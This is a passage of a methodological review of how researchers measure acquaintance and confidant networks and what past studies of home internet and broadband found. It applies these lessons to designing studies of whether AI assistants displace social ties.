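Random error averages out over many respondents, but three other errors do not. Respondents may not know that an acquaintance belongs to the group, as with diabetics or women who have recently given birth (transmission error). They may know unusually many or few of its members because of their own age, sex or neighbourhood (a barrier effect). They also forget people in large groups and overcount those in small ones (recall error). For example, a respondent who recalls five Michaels is estimated to know about 300 people, but has probably forgotten several other Michaels because the name is so common.

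McCormick and colleagues refined the method by relying on first names and choosing them carefully. People usually know their acquaintances' first names, which removes most transmission error. Barrier effects remain because names go in and out of fashion. A 30-year-old man will seem to know too many people if asked only about Michaels and too few if asked only about Roses. To correct for this, researchers can choose names whose holders together have the same mix of age and sex as the population. If women under 30 are a fifth of the country, they should be a fifth of the people with the chosen names. Walter, Bruce and Kyle work well together because they were popular in the early, middle and late twentieth century respectively. To limit recall error, each name should belong to only 0.1% to 0.2% of the population, and it should have no common nickname.

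They tested the advice by simulation. With a balanced set of twelve names, the simple formula did as well as their own statistical model, which estimates how much each group of respondents mixes with each group of acquaintances. With names popular early in the twentieth century, the formula overestimated the size of older people's networks and underestimated younger people's. The simulated answers came from the model itself, so the test shows that balance matters but doesn't measure how well real people remember which of their acquaintances have a given name.

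Compared with common names, rare names reduce the error from respondents forgetting people they know, but increase the error from chance. Twelve names that each cover 0.1% to 0.2% of the population together cover only 1.2% to 2.4%, which leaves a standard error of roughly 155 to 220 people for someone who knows 600.

Estimates of how many people someone knows also depend heavily on how they are calculated. In 2001, McCarty, Killworth and colleagues got an average of about 291 from their American surveys in *Comparing two methods for estimating network size*. McCormick and colleagues reanalysed the first-name questions from those surveys and got 750 with an earlier model and 611 with their own. A researcher who compared a published average from before assistants with a new one from a different estimator could mistake the difference in method for a gain or loss of hundreds of people.

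Unbalanced names could also distort a comparison between users and non-users. The names in McCarty and colleagues' survey, mostly male and middle-aged, inflate the simple estimate for younger respondents. If the heaviest users of assistants are young, this error would make them look better connected than they are. Lubbers and colleagues add that a set of mostly native names lowers the counts for migrants, and a set of occupations lowers the counts for students and retired people.

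### Can the formula detect a loss?

Owen has lost three people out of 500. With twelve names that cover 2% of the population, the chance that any of the three has one of those names is about 6%. About 94% of the time, his answers would be the same as last year's, and in nearly all other cases his network would appear to shrink by 50. Across a thousand people like Owen, the average estimate would correctly fall by about three, provided nothing else changed.

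People answer these questions differently the second time. Lubbers, Bojanowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Measurement Properties of Aggregated Relational Data and NSUM-Estimated Network Size*, interviewed 50 people in Barcelona twice, 10 to 15 days apart. The method ranked them by network size accurately both times, but the estimates were lower at the second interview and fluctuated most for the best-connected people. People don't lose a noticeable share of their acquaintances in two weeks, so a study that measured people before and after they began using an assistant, with no comparison group, could find shrinkage caused by repeating the interview. Fifty people in one city are too few to establish the size of this effect.

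The two-year contact rule that McCormick and colleagues use also delays the point at which a lost contact stops being counted. Someone Owen last rang the week before a trial began would still count as known when the trial ended a year later. Lubbers and colleagues' 2026 review lists surveys that use one year, or two to three months. Either would suit a trial better, but the results would be harder to compare with older figures.

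Large surveys over several years can still find real change. Among the studies in that review, Muñoz Rojas and colleagues report that people who took part in civic life came to have larger networks over time, while disruptive life events made little difference. McCarty and colleagues' second technique, the summation method, is also useful for detecting change. Respondents say how many people they know in each of several contexts, such as family, neighbourhood and work, and the researcher adds up the answers. The individual figures are guesses, but they can show a fall in the number of people known at work and no fall in the neighbourhood, which a single total can't.

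### Contact diaries

All of these questions depend on memory or a general impression. In a contact diary, respondents write down each person they deal with on the day it happens, usually noting how they know the person and how long they talked. Researchers have used diaries since 1961. The best known come from epidemiology. In a 2008 study led by Joël Mossong, 7,290 people in eight European countries recorded everyone they touched or spoke with face to face for one day, and they listed an average of 13.4 people.

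Unlike a clicker, a diary with names or initials distinguishes meeting one person ten times from meeting ten people once. It also measures how often people are in touch with whom, which is where the competing predictions about assistants differ. But short diaries miss rare contacts. If Owen rings his old colleague once a year, a one-week diary has a 2% chance of including the call, and even a hundred-day diary has only a 27% chance. Before-and-after diaries would show a drop in weekly conversations with close friends long before they showed any change in annual ones, so a researcher who used only diaries might wrongly conclude that contact with acquaintances was unaffected.

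### The Lubben scale, item by item

Researchers running trials of AI chatbots need a short measure, and several have used the Lubben Social Network Scale, which the social work scholar James Lubben developed to find isolated older people. The common version has six items, three about relatives followed by three matching ones about friends.

| Item, for relatives and then for friends | What the answer counts |
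|---|---|
| How many the respondent sees or hears from at least once a month | Contact that is taking place |
| How many the respondent feels at ease talking to about private matters | Possible confidants, even if they have not talked lately |
| How many the respondent feels close enough to call on for help | Expected help, even if the respondent has never asked |

*Social network characteristics, self-management behavior, and the mediating role of self-efficacy* labels these the active, confidant and support networks. Answering none scores 0, one person scores 1, two score 2, three or four score 3, five to eight score 4, and nine or more score 5, so the total runs from 0 to 30. According to *Social factors and the prevalence of social isolation*, a total below 12 indicates isolation because the respondent then averages fewer than two people per item. PhenX Toolkit's *Supplemental Information*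 adds a threshold of 6 for relatives or friends alone.

Ruth's score would fall by seven points if the three people she lost were the only friends she could confide in or call on, and if she used to see ten friends a month. Her friend items would go from 5, 3 and 3 to 4, 0 and 0. Owen's score would probably not change. He did not confide in any of his three, and he spoke to one of them only once a year. If he has nine other friends whom he sees every month, he would keep the full five points even if he had counted the man from the allotments as a friend.

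The answer categories are narrow for people with few friends and wide for people with many. This suits a screening test but is a drawback in a trial whose participants are mostly not isolated. The score does not change when someone goes from eight friends to five, or from forty to nine. It also does not change when someone starts calling a friend monthly instead of weekly. The 18-item form, Boston College's *Lubben Social Network Scale*, covers part of that gap by asking how often respondents are in touch with the relative they have most contact with, from less than monthly to daily.

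The scale and the "important matters" question can also give different results for the same person. Someone who begins taking worries to an assistant may name fewer people with whom they discussed important matters in the last six months, yet still feel at ease talking to just as many. That pattern would mean the person had stopped having those conversations with some people but, for now, had kept the relationships. A trial would need both measures to detect it.

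### What each instrument detects

The "important matters" question and the Lubben scale are the easiest instruments to fit into a survey or trial, but they provide the least information about acquaintances. The five names from the "important matters" question are less than 1% of a network of 550, and the Lubben scale has no item for people who are neither relatives nor friends. A study that relies on these instruments and finds no change therefore provides little evidence about the outer network.

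The eleven minutes in the table is Burt's planning figure for the full set of items. *Social connection and sociodemographic predictors of stroke caregivers' burden* gives the five to ten minutes for the Lubben scale. The other times are estimates based on ten to fifteen seconds per question, half a minute per diary entry and, for Fischer's questions, the time Kelly and colleagues needed for a shorter list.

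| Instrument | Close ties | Acquaintances | Bridging ties | Change over time | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fischer's name generators | Yes | A few, if they meet a listed need | Only if the interviewer asks who knows whom | Yes, person by person | 20 or more |
| "Important matters" question | Yes, mixed with people who are not close | Only those consulted on something important | Among five people at most | Yes, but a shorter list may mean fewer things to discuss | 11 |
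| Position generator | Only as holders of listed jobs | Yes, by occupation | Roughly, from the range of jobs | Only when the last contact in a job goes | 3 to 5 |
| Resource generator | Yes, for practical help | Some, when no closer person fits | Poorly | Only when the last contact with a skill goes | 6 to 8 |
| Scale-up with twelve names | Not separately | Yes, as a total | No | In large samples with a comparison group | 2 to 3 |
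| Contact diary | Yes | Those met while the diary runs | Only with added questions | Yes, for frequent contacts | 6 to 7 a day |
| Lubben scale, six items | Yes, up to nine per item | No | No | Yes, for people with few close ties | 5 to 10 |

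## 1995 to 2004: home internet use and the first displacement studies

In the mid-1990s most American homes had no internet connection, so researchers could interview people before and after they went online. A team at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh did this in a trial named HomeNet, using simpler questions than those sociologists had developed to measure social networks.

### HomeNet

In 1995 and 1996 the psychologist Robert Kraut and his colleagues gave a computer and internet access to 93 Pittsburgh families, recruited through four high school journalism programmes and four community development organisations. Software logged each person's hours online, email and website visits. *Internet paradox* (1998) covers 169 people in 73 of the households over their first year or two online.

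The surveys measured three kinds of contact. Family communication was the time participants spent talking with others in their household. The local social circle was the number of people in the Pittsburgh area they socialised with at least once a month. The distant social circle was the number of people elsewhere whom they talked to or visited at least once a year. All three declined more among participants who spent more hours online, though the result for the distant circle was only marginally significant. These participants also became lonelier and reported more stress and more symptoms of depression.

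These effects were small. ABC-CLIO, a publisher of reference books, notes that the average local circle shrank by one person, from 24 to 23. The *New York Times* put the study on its front page under the headline "Sad, Lonely World Discovered in Cyberspace". The newspaper reported that an hour online per week was associated with a loss of 2.7 people from a social circle averaging 66, and with rises of 1% on the depression scale and 0.4% on the loneliness scale. The drop from 24 to 23 is the average change for everyone in the trial, including people who hardly went online, while the 2.7 comes from comparing heavier users with lighter ones.

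HomeNet therefore separated parts of the network from the start, but by distance, which is a poor guide to closeness. A sister in Boston belonged to the distant circle, and a best friend counted the same as someone from a monthly book club. The contact thresholds also left gaps. Owen rings a former colleague once a year about his tax return. That colleague would have counted if he lived in another state, but would have belonged to neither circle if he lived across town.

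### What else could explain the declines

HomeNet had no comparison group of similar families without the internet, so nobody can say how much of the drop from 24 to 23 would have happened anyway. Some drop could be expected because the participants began with unusually strong social ties, and people who start high on any measure tend to score closer to average the next time. Many also came from high schools, where pupils graduate and lose touch with classmates.

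Those objections explain an average decline more easily than they explain why heavier users declined more. To explain the latter, whatever reduced people's contacts must also have led them to spend more time online. This is plausible, since a teenager whose friends leave for college has fewer people to see and more empty evenings, and would end the year with a smaller circle and heavy internet use even if the internet had no effect. Kraut's team controlled statistically for how sociable and how lonely each person was at the start, which accounts for people who were already isolated but not for those who became isolated during the trial for reasons other than internet use.

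When these families went online, few of their friends and relatives had internet access at home, so they could email few people they already knew. Time spent emailing someone also did not make participants feel closer to that person, according to ABC-CLIO, while time spent talking face to face did.

### The follow-up and the second sample

The team surveyed the original participants again in February 1998, two to three years after they first went online. *Internet Paradox Revisited*, published in 2002, reports that the negative effects had dissipated among the 208 people who could be followed. A chapter adapted from it, by Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues (2001) in *Internet Evolution and Social Impact*, reports that over the whole period, internet use no longer predicted any change in family communication or in either social circle, and only the link with stress remained.

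The researchers found that the effect of internet use on loneliness and depressive symptoms changed over time. Heavier use went with more depressive symptoms in the first 12 to 18 months and with fewer after that. Loneliness rose with use at first and then stopped rising. They reported no such reversal for the size of either social circle. The earlier effects on network size may have faded, or they may have been partly chance and so did not appear in a longer study with more people.

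The second study began as a randomized experiment. The researchers recruited households that had recently bought a computer or a television, 406 people in the journal version and 446 in the chapter. They offered free internet service to a random half of the computer buyers and gave the other half $225. Within six months, 94% of the first group had internet access, but so did 84% of the second, who had bought it themselves. Because the gap was only ten points, even if internet access had reduced each person's contacts by two, the group averages would have differed by only 0.2. The researchers dropped this comparison and instead analysed everyone by how much they used the internet, with the television buyers, 28% of whom were online, as a partial control.

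This time the results were mostly good. The local and distant circles of people who used the internet more grew by more, and these people saw friends and family in person more often. They also became more trusting, although they knew less about Pittsburgh and were less keen to stay there. Watching television was the only home activity that declined overall. The published coefficients (0.12 for the local circle, 0.15 for the distant one) can't be converted into numbers of people. They appear to be on different scales, since a coefficient of 0.01 for stress is statistically significant while one of 0.03 for community involvement is not.

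Extraverts who used the internet more became less lonely and more involved in their communities, while introverts who used it more became lonelier, a pattern the team called "rich get richer". There was little support for the opposite hypothesis, that the internet would compensate people who lacked company. The reported differences concern mood and community involvement, and the chapter does not report that extraverts' social circles grew faster than introverts'.

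The second study relied on participants' own reports of their internet use. For participants whose connections the team could monitor, these reports correlated with the number of logged sessions at only 0.55 and 0.42. The correlations are low partly because participants reported hours while the logs counted sessions, but a study that uses reported hours will still put some people in the wrong group.

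The team also asked each participant to name the five relatives or friends in the area, and the five outside it, who were nearest to them in age, and to rate at every survey how close they felt to each one. Selecting by age avoids the usual bias towards a respondent's favourite people, and repeating the ratings for the same ten names shows whether particular relationships are weakening. This method would have had a fair chance of detecting Ruth's losses but little chance of detecting Owen's.

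### Where the hours came from

The HomeNet team measured the size of people's social circles, while Norman Nie, a political scientist at Stanford, studied how people spent their time. *Internet and Society* (Nie and Erbring, 2000) presented survey results in which heavy internet users reported spending less time with their families. Nie then moved to time diaries, in which people record what they did and with whom.

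*Internet Use, Interpersonal Relations, and Sociability* (Nie, Hillygus and Erbring, 2008) found that the effect of internet use on time with other people depended on where they went online. Internet use at home was associated with much less time with friends and family, more strongly on weekends than on weekdays. Use at work was associated with less time with colleagues but had little effect on time with friends and family. The paper described this as a "hydraulic" theory, another name for the idea that time online displaces time spent on other things. Stanford GSB (2002) had summarised the main results six years earlier.

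A testable prediction of the theory is that using an assistant mostly at the office reduces contact with colleagues, many of whom are acquaintances, while using one in the evening reduces contact with a partner or children.

ClickZ's *Internet Edges Out Family Time More Than TV Time* reports Nie's later estimates from a June 2004 survey of 4,839 Americans aged 18 to 64. Each hour online was associated with 23.5 fewer minutes with family and 10 fewer minutes of television. The average user spent three hours a day online, which corresponds to 70 fewer minutes with family.

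These figures compare different people, who differ in more than internet use. Someone who lives alone has no family to eat dinner with and more free evening hours to spend online. A diary study would record long hours online and little family time, even though the internet had displaced nothing. Following the same people as they start using the internet helps separate displacement from these differences. The time-use researcher Jonathan Gershuny did this with diaries from a nationally representative British panel, and in *Web-use and Net-nerds* the apparent harm to sociability disappeared. People who started using the web spent more time going out to cinemas and restaurants.

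Gershuny's result is more convincing than Nie's because his method removes all the fixed differences between people that could bias Nie's comparison. But it still concerns only hours, and neither researcher could have detected a loss of acquaintances, because short diaries miss rare contacts.

Asking people directly whether the internet has changed their social lives is not a very useful way to measure any change. In a Pew Research Center survey, roughly nine in ten internet users said that their time online had no impact on the time they spent with friends or family or at social events, almost the same share as in early 2001. People are less likely to notice that they have stopped asking a neighbour for advice than that they have stopped having dinner with their family.

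### Netville

The sociologists Keith Hampton and Barry Wellman studied acquaintances more directly in a new suburb near Toronto that they called Netville. Its developers promised buyers a high-speed local network. Of 109 homes, 64 got the connection and 45 never did, so the researchers could compare neighbours who had bought similar houses at about the same time. Hampton also lived there during the research.

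In their 2003 account, residents with the connection recognised about three times as many neighbours as residents without it (roughly 25 against 8), talked with twice as many and had visited 1.5 times as many. The additional ties were mostly weaker ones, and connected residents knew neighbours spread more widely across the suburb. The concern from HomeNet was that people would replace nearby contacts with distant ones, but in Netville the number of nearby contacts grew.

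The network came with a neighbourhood email list, which residents used to introduce themselves, arrange social events and organise complaints against the developer. It gave them a new way to reach the neighbours the researchers were counting. The residents had also all just moved in, so they had few local ties to lose. The study is good evidence that a communication tool can create acquaintances, but it offers little guidance on assistants that answer questions themselves. A resident who asks an assistant about a leaking gutter does not meet the neighbour who would have replied on the list.

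### Broadband as an accidental experiment

HomeNet's second study failed as an experiment because people in the control group could buy internet access themselves. Economists later found places where people could not buy access, for reasons unrelated to how sociable they were.

In the United Kingdom, broadband mostly ran over copper telephone wires, and the signal weakened with the length of wire between a home and its telephone exchange. The first two kilometres cut the speed by about half, and until 2008 homes with more than 4.2 kilometres of wire might not get broadband at all. The exchanges dated from the 1930s, when wire length did not affect phone calls. Families had therefore not chosen their homes with internet speed in mind, so distance could make connection speeds vary somewhat randomly between households.

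People living near an exchange might still differ in other ways, such as being more likely to live in a town centre. To address this, Geraci, Nardotto and colleagues (2022), in *Broadband Internet and social capital*, used annual surveys of the same people before and after broadband spread in 2005 to test whether those near an exchange changed more than those far from one. Before 2005, the two groups' trends did not differ significantly.

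After 2005, people 1.8 kilometres closer to an exchange were 4.7% less likely to belong to or take part in a civic organisation such as a trade union, political party or voluntary group, a fall of about 1.3 percentage points from an average of 28%. For voluntary, environmental and scouting groups, the relative fall was 7.8%. The researchers found no significant effect on relationships with friends, and concluded that fast internet had displaced "bridging" but not "bonding" social capital.

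This pattern looks like a loss of acquaintances with close ties intact, but the measures do not quite establish it. The friendship measure recorded only whether someone met friends at least once or twice a week, so it could not detect a drop from daily to weekly meetings, or from monthly to none. Membership of an organisation is not a count of ties either, since someone can leave a voluntary group and keep every friend they made there, or belong to a trade union without knowing anyone in it. An earlier version, *Broadband Internet and Social Capital* (Geraci, Nardotto and colleagues, 2018), also reported a decline in "offline interaction", but the published abstract reports a decline only in civic and political engagement.

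Among people living one kilometre closer to an exchange, about five more per thousand reported having broadband at home, and about seven fewer per thousand took part in an organisation. Even if all five had quit because of the internet, that would not account for seven. Unless the broadband answers are wrong, most of the effect must have come from people who would have had a connection anyway and used it more because it was faster. The researchers distrust those answers because many respondents did not know what kind of connection they had.

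After reunification, the state telephone company laid optical fibre in 213 areas covering 11% of East German households. Fibre was the most advanced technology for phone calls, but it turned out to be incompatible with DSL, the standard for home broadband, so many of these areas went without fast internet for years. *Surfing Alone* (Bauernschuster, Falck and Woessmann, 2014) used the fibre areas to estimate how broadband affected social life. Households there did not differ significantly from others in income, education or age, or in how sociable they had been in 2001. Deutsche Telekom partly funded the study.

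The researchers found no negative effects on any of their measures, which included going to bars and concerts, visiting friends and relatives, volunteering and taking part in local politics. An index combining all the measures rose significantly, but the margins of error for the separate measures were wide. In two of the three years they used, the survey also asked about visits to neighbours, acquaintances, friends and relatives in a single question, so the answers might not have changed if people had seen more of their relatives and less of their neighbours.

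In both studies, broadband did not noticeably reduce time with friends, but their findings on organisations differ. Geraci and colleagues suggest that British users went online more for shopping and entertainment, while German users did so more for community affairs and keeping in touch. This descriptive evidence does not settle the matter, but it fits HomeNet, where the same technology had different effects on different people.

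### What fading effects mean for short trials

HomeNet is often cited as an example of harm that wore off. Whether it gives developers a reason not to worry about early signs of harm from assistants depends on why the effects faded, and Kiesler and colleagues acknowledge that following one group over time cannot distinguish between the possible reasons.

One possible explanation is that the participants changed. New users may spend a lot of time working out what a technology is for, then settle into habits that fit around the rest of their lives. The same could well happen with assistants.

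Another possible explanation is that the internet changed. From 1995 to 1998 the number of Americans with access at home more than quadrupled, so participants' friends and relatives came online and could write back. The researchers lean towards this explanation because their second sample was already doing well in 1998 and 1999. It would give no reassurance about assistants, because email becomes more useful for keeping in touch as more friends get it, but a person doesn't have more contact with friends because they all use ChatGPT.

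An effect can also appear to fade when it has not. In Britain, the fall in participation in voluntary, environmental and scouting groups was 9.2% in 2005 to 2008 and was no longer statistically significant in 2010 to 2017. But the difference between the two periods was not significant either, and for organisations of all kinds the effect was nearly as large in the later period (4.1%) as in the earlier one (4.9%).

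The HomeNet results suggest that a rise in loneliness among new users during a one- or two-month trial of an assistant would be weak evidence of how lonely they will be in three years, because the rise could be temporary. With acquaintances, a trial that short is at least as likely to make the opposite error and miss a lasting loss of contact. Loneliness can change within weeks, but when two people talk only once a year, researchers can't see that they have lost touch until the year is over.

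Recruiting new users in several waves would help separate the explanations. Suppose one group starts using an assistant in 2026 and another in 2027, and researchers survey both in 2028. If the effect depends on experience, the groups should differ in 2028, and the second group should then resemble the first group in 2027. If the effect depends on what assistants can do, or on how many other people use them, both groups should change together. Each wave would also need a comparison group that does not use assistants for the whole period. HomeNet's second study lost most of its contrast between users and non-users within six months.

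## 2004 to 2013: the reported loss of confidants and the errors behind it

HomeNet covered a few hundred people in one city. In 2006 three sociologists reported a much larger loss of contact, using a survey designed to represent all American adults, and named the internet and mobile phones among the possible causes. Researchers spent the next decade working out how much of that loss was real and how much came from how the survey collected its answers.

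### A missing confidant

In *Social Isolation in America*, McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Brashears (2006) compared the 1,531 people who answered the General Social Survey's "important matters" question in 1985 with the 1,467 who answered it in 2004. The average number of confidants fell from 2.94 to 2.08. The share of people who named nobody rose from 10.0% to 24.6%, and the most common answer changed from three names to none.

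People named 22% fewer relatives and 38% fewer confidants from outside the family. The share naming a neighbour fell from 18.5% to 7.9%, and the share naming a fellow group member fell from 26.1% to 11.8%. McPherson and colleagues concluded that the ties connecting people to their neighbourhoods and communities had withered.

Apart from demographic questions, the survey had asked few of the same questions in both years, so the researchers could only speculate about causes. Respondents may have taken "discuss" to mean talking face to face and left out friends they mostly phoned or emailed, in which case technology had changed their answers but not their relationships. Longer working hours and commutes may also have left families short of time, so that they kept up by phone and email with people they no longer visited. McPherson and colleagues also cited a suggestion that computers foster a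 wide, scattered set of weak ties in place of a few strong ones, which is the reverse of the prediction that assistants will shrink the outer network.

### The married graduates who named nobody

In 2009 Fischer argued in *The 2004 GSS Finding of Shrunken Social Networks* that the 2004 answers were too strange to be right. The survey's staff had already found that they had recorded 41 people as naming nobody when those people's answers were missing. After the correction, the share of people without a confidant was 8.1% in 1985 and 22.6% in 2004, so most of the reported rise remained.

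Fischer looked at groups that ought to contain very few isolated people. Among people with postgraduate degrees, 16% named nobody in 2004, compared with 1% in 1985. Among married people, who live with a possible confidant, the share rose from 7% to 22%. Of the 88 respondents in 2004 who were married, had a postgraduate degree and seemed friendly to the interviewer, 18% named nobody, compared with none of the 102 similar people in the 1980s surveys.

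Answers to other questions also contradicted the finding. In 2002, the same survey asked people how many friends and relatives they felt close enough with to discuss personal problems, not counting colleagues and family at home. Only 5% reported none.

Fischer suspected that some error had changed the answers of a random 15% to 20% of respondents to "nobody". To test this, he changed the answers of a random 20% of the 1985 respondents to "nobody". This gave 27% with no confidant, close to the 25% in the unweighted 2004 data. The other answers fit less well. In the simulation, 15% of people named five confidants, but only 7% did in 2004. Fischer's percentages also imply that people who named anyone named about 3.3 confidants in 1985 and 2.8 in 2004. An error that only changed random people's answers to "nobody" can't explain that drop.

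McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Brashears (2009), in *Models and Marginals*, agreed that the 2004 data contained too many zeros (respondents recorded as having no confidants), as they had warned in 2006. To estimate the excess, they assumed that people gain and lose confidants at random. The number of confidants then follows a Poisson distribution, in which the average determines the share of people with none. If the average is 2, for example, the share is *e*⁻², or about 14%. Any zeros beyond the expected number probably have another cause, such as a tired respondent. This method gave estimates of 42 excess zeros in 1985 and 208 in 2004. Without these zeros, the share of people with no confidant still rose from about 6% to 10%, and the average still fell by about one confidant. McPherson and colleagues also conceded that they had been wrong to emphasise the raw averages and percentages in 2006.

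Their model deals with false zeros better than with lists that are too short. A respondent in a hurry may stop after two names instead of four, and the model would treat two as the true number. McPherson and colleagues did adjust for unanswered questions and for how cooperative each respondent seemed, but a respondent who seemed friendly can also cut a list short.

### Comparing users with non-users

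Keith Hampton, who had lived in Netville, and his colleagues tested the suspicion that technology was isolating people. Pew Research Center's *Social Isolation and New Technology* (2009) found that people who used mobile phones and the internet were no more isolated than others and often had more varied networks.

Users and non-users answered the same questionnaire in the same year, so a badly placed question would have shortened both groups' lists. This makes the comparison more reliable than one between 1985 and 2004. Sociable people may have been more eager to get phones, so the result doesn't show that phones widened anyone's network. But if the technology had caused a typical user to lose a confidant, Hampton's team would probably have seen some sign of it.

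### How a few interviewers can shrink a nation's networks

The interviewer asks more questions for each name on the "important matters" list, so an answer of "nobody" ends the topic at once.

Anthony Paik and Kenneth Sanchagrin examined the 2004 results interviewer by interviewer. Some interviewers recorded highly improbable levels of isolation, according to their abstract, which is reprinted in Lewis (2013), *Buddy system*. Across several national surveys, average networks were smaller where interviewers' results differed more. Interviewers usually work in one area, so their results could differ because the places do, but Paik and Sanchagrin compared the interviewers who had unusual results with others in the same areas and rejected that explanation.

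An invented example shows how much a few interviewers can distort a survey's results. Suppose 50 interviewers each question 20 people. The average respondent has three confidants, and one in 20 has none. In the first survey, every interviewer records the answers correctly. In a second survey twenty years later, people's relationships are the same, but ten interviewers have noticed that entering "nobody" saves time. Each does this for 15 of their 20 respondents and correctly records the other five, who name three people on average.

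| Second survey | 40 careful interviewers | 10 hurried interviewers | All 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Recorded as naming nobody | 40 (5%) | 150 (75%) | 190 (19%) |
| Names recorded | 2,400 | 150 | 2,550 |
| Average names | 3.0 | 0.75 | 2.55 |

The researchers would report that isolation had almost quadrupled and that the average person had lost nearly half a confidant. They would also see the puzzling result that Fischer found among graduates. Hurried interviewers question a fifth of any group and enter "nobody" three times out of four, so about 15% of even the best-connected people would seem to have no confidant.

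Ordinary significance tests would not reveal interviewer effects in a survey of 1,000 people, because they treat the answers as independent. *Interviewer Effects on a Network-Size Filter Question* (Josten and Trappmann, 2016) reports that up to 22% of the variation in network size in Paik and Sanchagrin's study was between interviewers. The standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of interviews per interviewer and *ρ* is that share. With 20 interviews each and a share of 22%, the divisor is 5.2, so 1,000 interviews carry about as much information as 190 independent ones. The correction widens the margin of error but does not change the false average. To find the cause, researchers have to tabulate the answers by interviewer.

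Interviewers may differ innocently, for example because one asks "Anyone else?" more patiently than another. Josten and Trappmann looked for deliberate shortcuts in a German panel survey, which interviews the same people every year. In the first two years, interviewers asked how many close friends and relatives people had outside the household. In the third year, they also had to ask five questions about each of up to three of those contacts. Interviewers who visited homes earned a fixed sum per interview and worked without close supervision, while telephone interviewers earned an hourly wage and supervisors listened to their calls.

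After the change, the share of people with fewer than three contacts rose from 28.7% to 40.2% in home interviews, but only from 13.6% to 14.1% by telephone. Home interviews already produced smaller networks before the change, perhaps because isolated people are harder to reach by phone, so the change over time is better evidence than the gap between the two methods. Few respondents could have caused the rise, because none had been asked the extra questions before. Josten and Trappmann expected interviewers to record smaller networks as they gained practice, but found no such trend. The interviewers seem to have recognised the shortcut early or not used it.

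Asking for a number instead of names leaves interviewers less room to influence the answer. Marsden (2001), in *Interviewer Effects in Measuring Network Size Using a Single Name Generator*, studied a 1998 question that asked people to name their good friends. According to Josten and Trappmann, he later published an estimate that interviewers accounted for 13% of the variation in those lists, compared with 4% to 5% for a question that asked only how many friends people had.

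### Tired respondents and an election year

Respondents can learn the same shortcut. In 2004, interviewers asked about membership of organisations just before the confidant question. People who belonged to any were asked to give the name, address, telephone number and website of one of them, and the name and number of one of its leaders. After that, they might well have guessed that naming a friend would lead to more questions. The 41 miscoded people included an unusually large number of organisation members who had refused to give those details.

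This cannot be the whole explanation. People who belonged to no organisation were never asked the extra questions, yet 34% of them named nobody in 2004, compared with 8% in 1987. Fatigue probably contributed too. McPherson and colleagues found that each unanswered question among the ten before the confidant question raised the odds of naming nobody by about half.

*Contributions of the General Social Survey to Egocentric Network Research* (Marsden, Fekete and Baum, 2019) describes an experiment in the 2010 survey. Interviewers asked some respondents the confidant question midway through the interview, in a context like that of the 1985 survey, and asked others near the end, in a context like that of 2004.

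| Survey | Named nobody | Average number named |
|---|---|---|
| 1985, as first published | 10.0% | 2.94 |
| 2004, as first published | 24.6% | 2.08 |
| 2010, question midway | about 5% | 2.5 |
| 2010, question near the end | over 20% | 2.1 |

Changing where the question appeared and what surrounded it was enough to reproduce the whole reported rise in isolation. In an online experiment the same year, Matthew Brashears, one of the three researchers behind the 2006 finding, got results close to those of the midway group. Interviewer fatigue or learning may explain part of the difference, since Paik and Sanchagrin found larger interviewer effects in the 2010 versions where both were more likely.

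The experiment explains less of the fall in the average. Moving the question changed the average by 0.4, about half of the reported drop of 0.86. The midway figure of 2.5 is still below the 1985 average of 2.94, and Marsden and colleagues conclude that core networks may have shrunk somewhat, though not because more people have nobody to talk to.

Earlier questions can also change what "important matters" means to a respondent. Marsden and colleagues describe pretests in which most people said they had discussed education after answering several questions about it. The 2004 survey took place during a bitter presidential election. In *Important Matters in Political Context* (2017), Lee and Bearman argue that many respondents therefore understood important matters as political ones, which shortened their lists. Someone who talks to her sister about money and illness but never about politics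 might leave her sister out. Lee and Bearman found a stronger effect among people interested in politics. They regard the reported rise in social isolation as unfounded, but suggest that people may have become more isolated politically.

### Short lists look like lost acquaintances

The errors also distort which ties seem to be missing. Marsden and colleagues cite evidence that people name their closest contacts first, and that the fourth and fifth people named are noticeably less close than the first three. Anything that shortens a list therefore removes the weaker ties. Between 1985 and 2004, the share of people who named four or five confidants fell from 33.0% to 15.3%.

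Respondents who gave shorter lists would have left out neighbours and fellow club members before spouses and parents, even if nobody had lost touch with a neighbour. The 2006 figures are therefore weaker evidence of a decline in community ties than they appear. For the same reason, leaving one name off her list could make Ruth, who had lost close friends, look like Owen, who had lost contacts on the edge of his network.

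### Web forms and Hampton's alternative

Without an interviewer, a web survey avoids interviewer shortcuts, but nobody prompts respondents for more names, so they can type one and move on. Survey researchers call this satisficing, or giving an answer just good enough to continue.

In Small's online survey, the typical respondent named about 1.7 people, and 17% named nobody, more than three times the share in the midway group of 2010. Brashears's online survey had less of this problem, so results depend on how a web survey is designed as well as on its being online. A researcher who compared Small's 1.7 with the 2.94 from face-to-face interviews in 1985 could easily report the loss of another confidant.

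In *A restricted multiple generator approach to enumerate personal support networks*, Hampton later proposed replacing the single question with several that ask respondents to name the people who support them. Hampton argues that this may reduce the differences between answers given online, by phone and in person. Several questions should help because a hurried person who types one name for each still produces a list. An election is also less likely to change how people interpret questions about particular kinds of support. However, researchers can't compare the results directly with those of 1985, and the method, like Fischer's ten questions, still misses most acquaintances.

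### Asking the same people again

Interviewing the same people twice removes differences between samples, but by the second interview people know that naming someone leads to more questions. Their lists could shrink for that reason alone, as the estimates did in the repeated interviews in Barcelona.

In 2006 McPherson had interviewers phone 839 of the 2004 respondents and ask the question again. According to Fischer, their answers were closer to those of the 1985 respondents than to their own from 2004. McPherson pointed out that these people had agreed to a second interview, had answered by telephone, and might have heard about the 2006 finding in the news. They may also have been less tired than in 2004. These influences could have outweighed any learned reluctance, so without a comparison group the size and even the direction of the error are hard to predict.

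The people whom respondents name as confidants change, as well as how many they name. Marsden and colleagues describe a study that questioned graduate students three times during their first year, in which well over half of the confidants changed.

### How a study of assistants could repeat the error

Suppose researchers use a web survey to compare 500 heavy users of assistants (more than an hour a day) with 500 light users, and everyone actually has three confidants. If 30% of the heavy users but only 10% of the light users get impatient with the form and stop after one name, the heavy users would average 2.4 names and the light users 2.8.

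The false gap of 0.4 is as large as the one caused by moving the question in 2010. Most of the missing names would be those of less close friends and colleagues, so the result would look like evidence that assistants displace weaker ties. Researchers can check whether heavy users answer faster by recording how long each person spends on each page of a web survey.

Some people may also ask an assistant to fill in the survey for them. An assistant that doesn't know whom they confide in may leave the list empty, which would look like isolation, or invent a typical list, which could hide a real loss. If it invented different names each time, their confidants would appear to change from one survey to the next.

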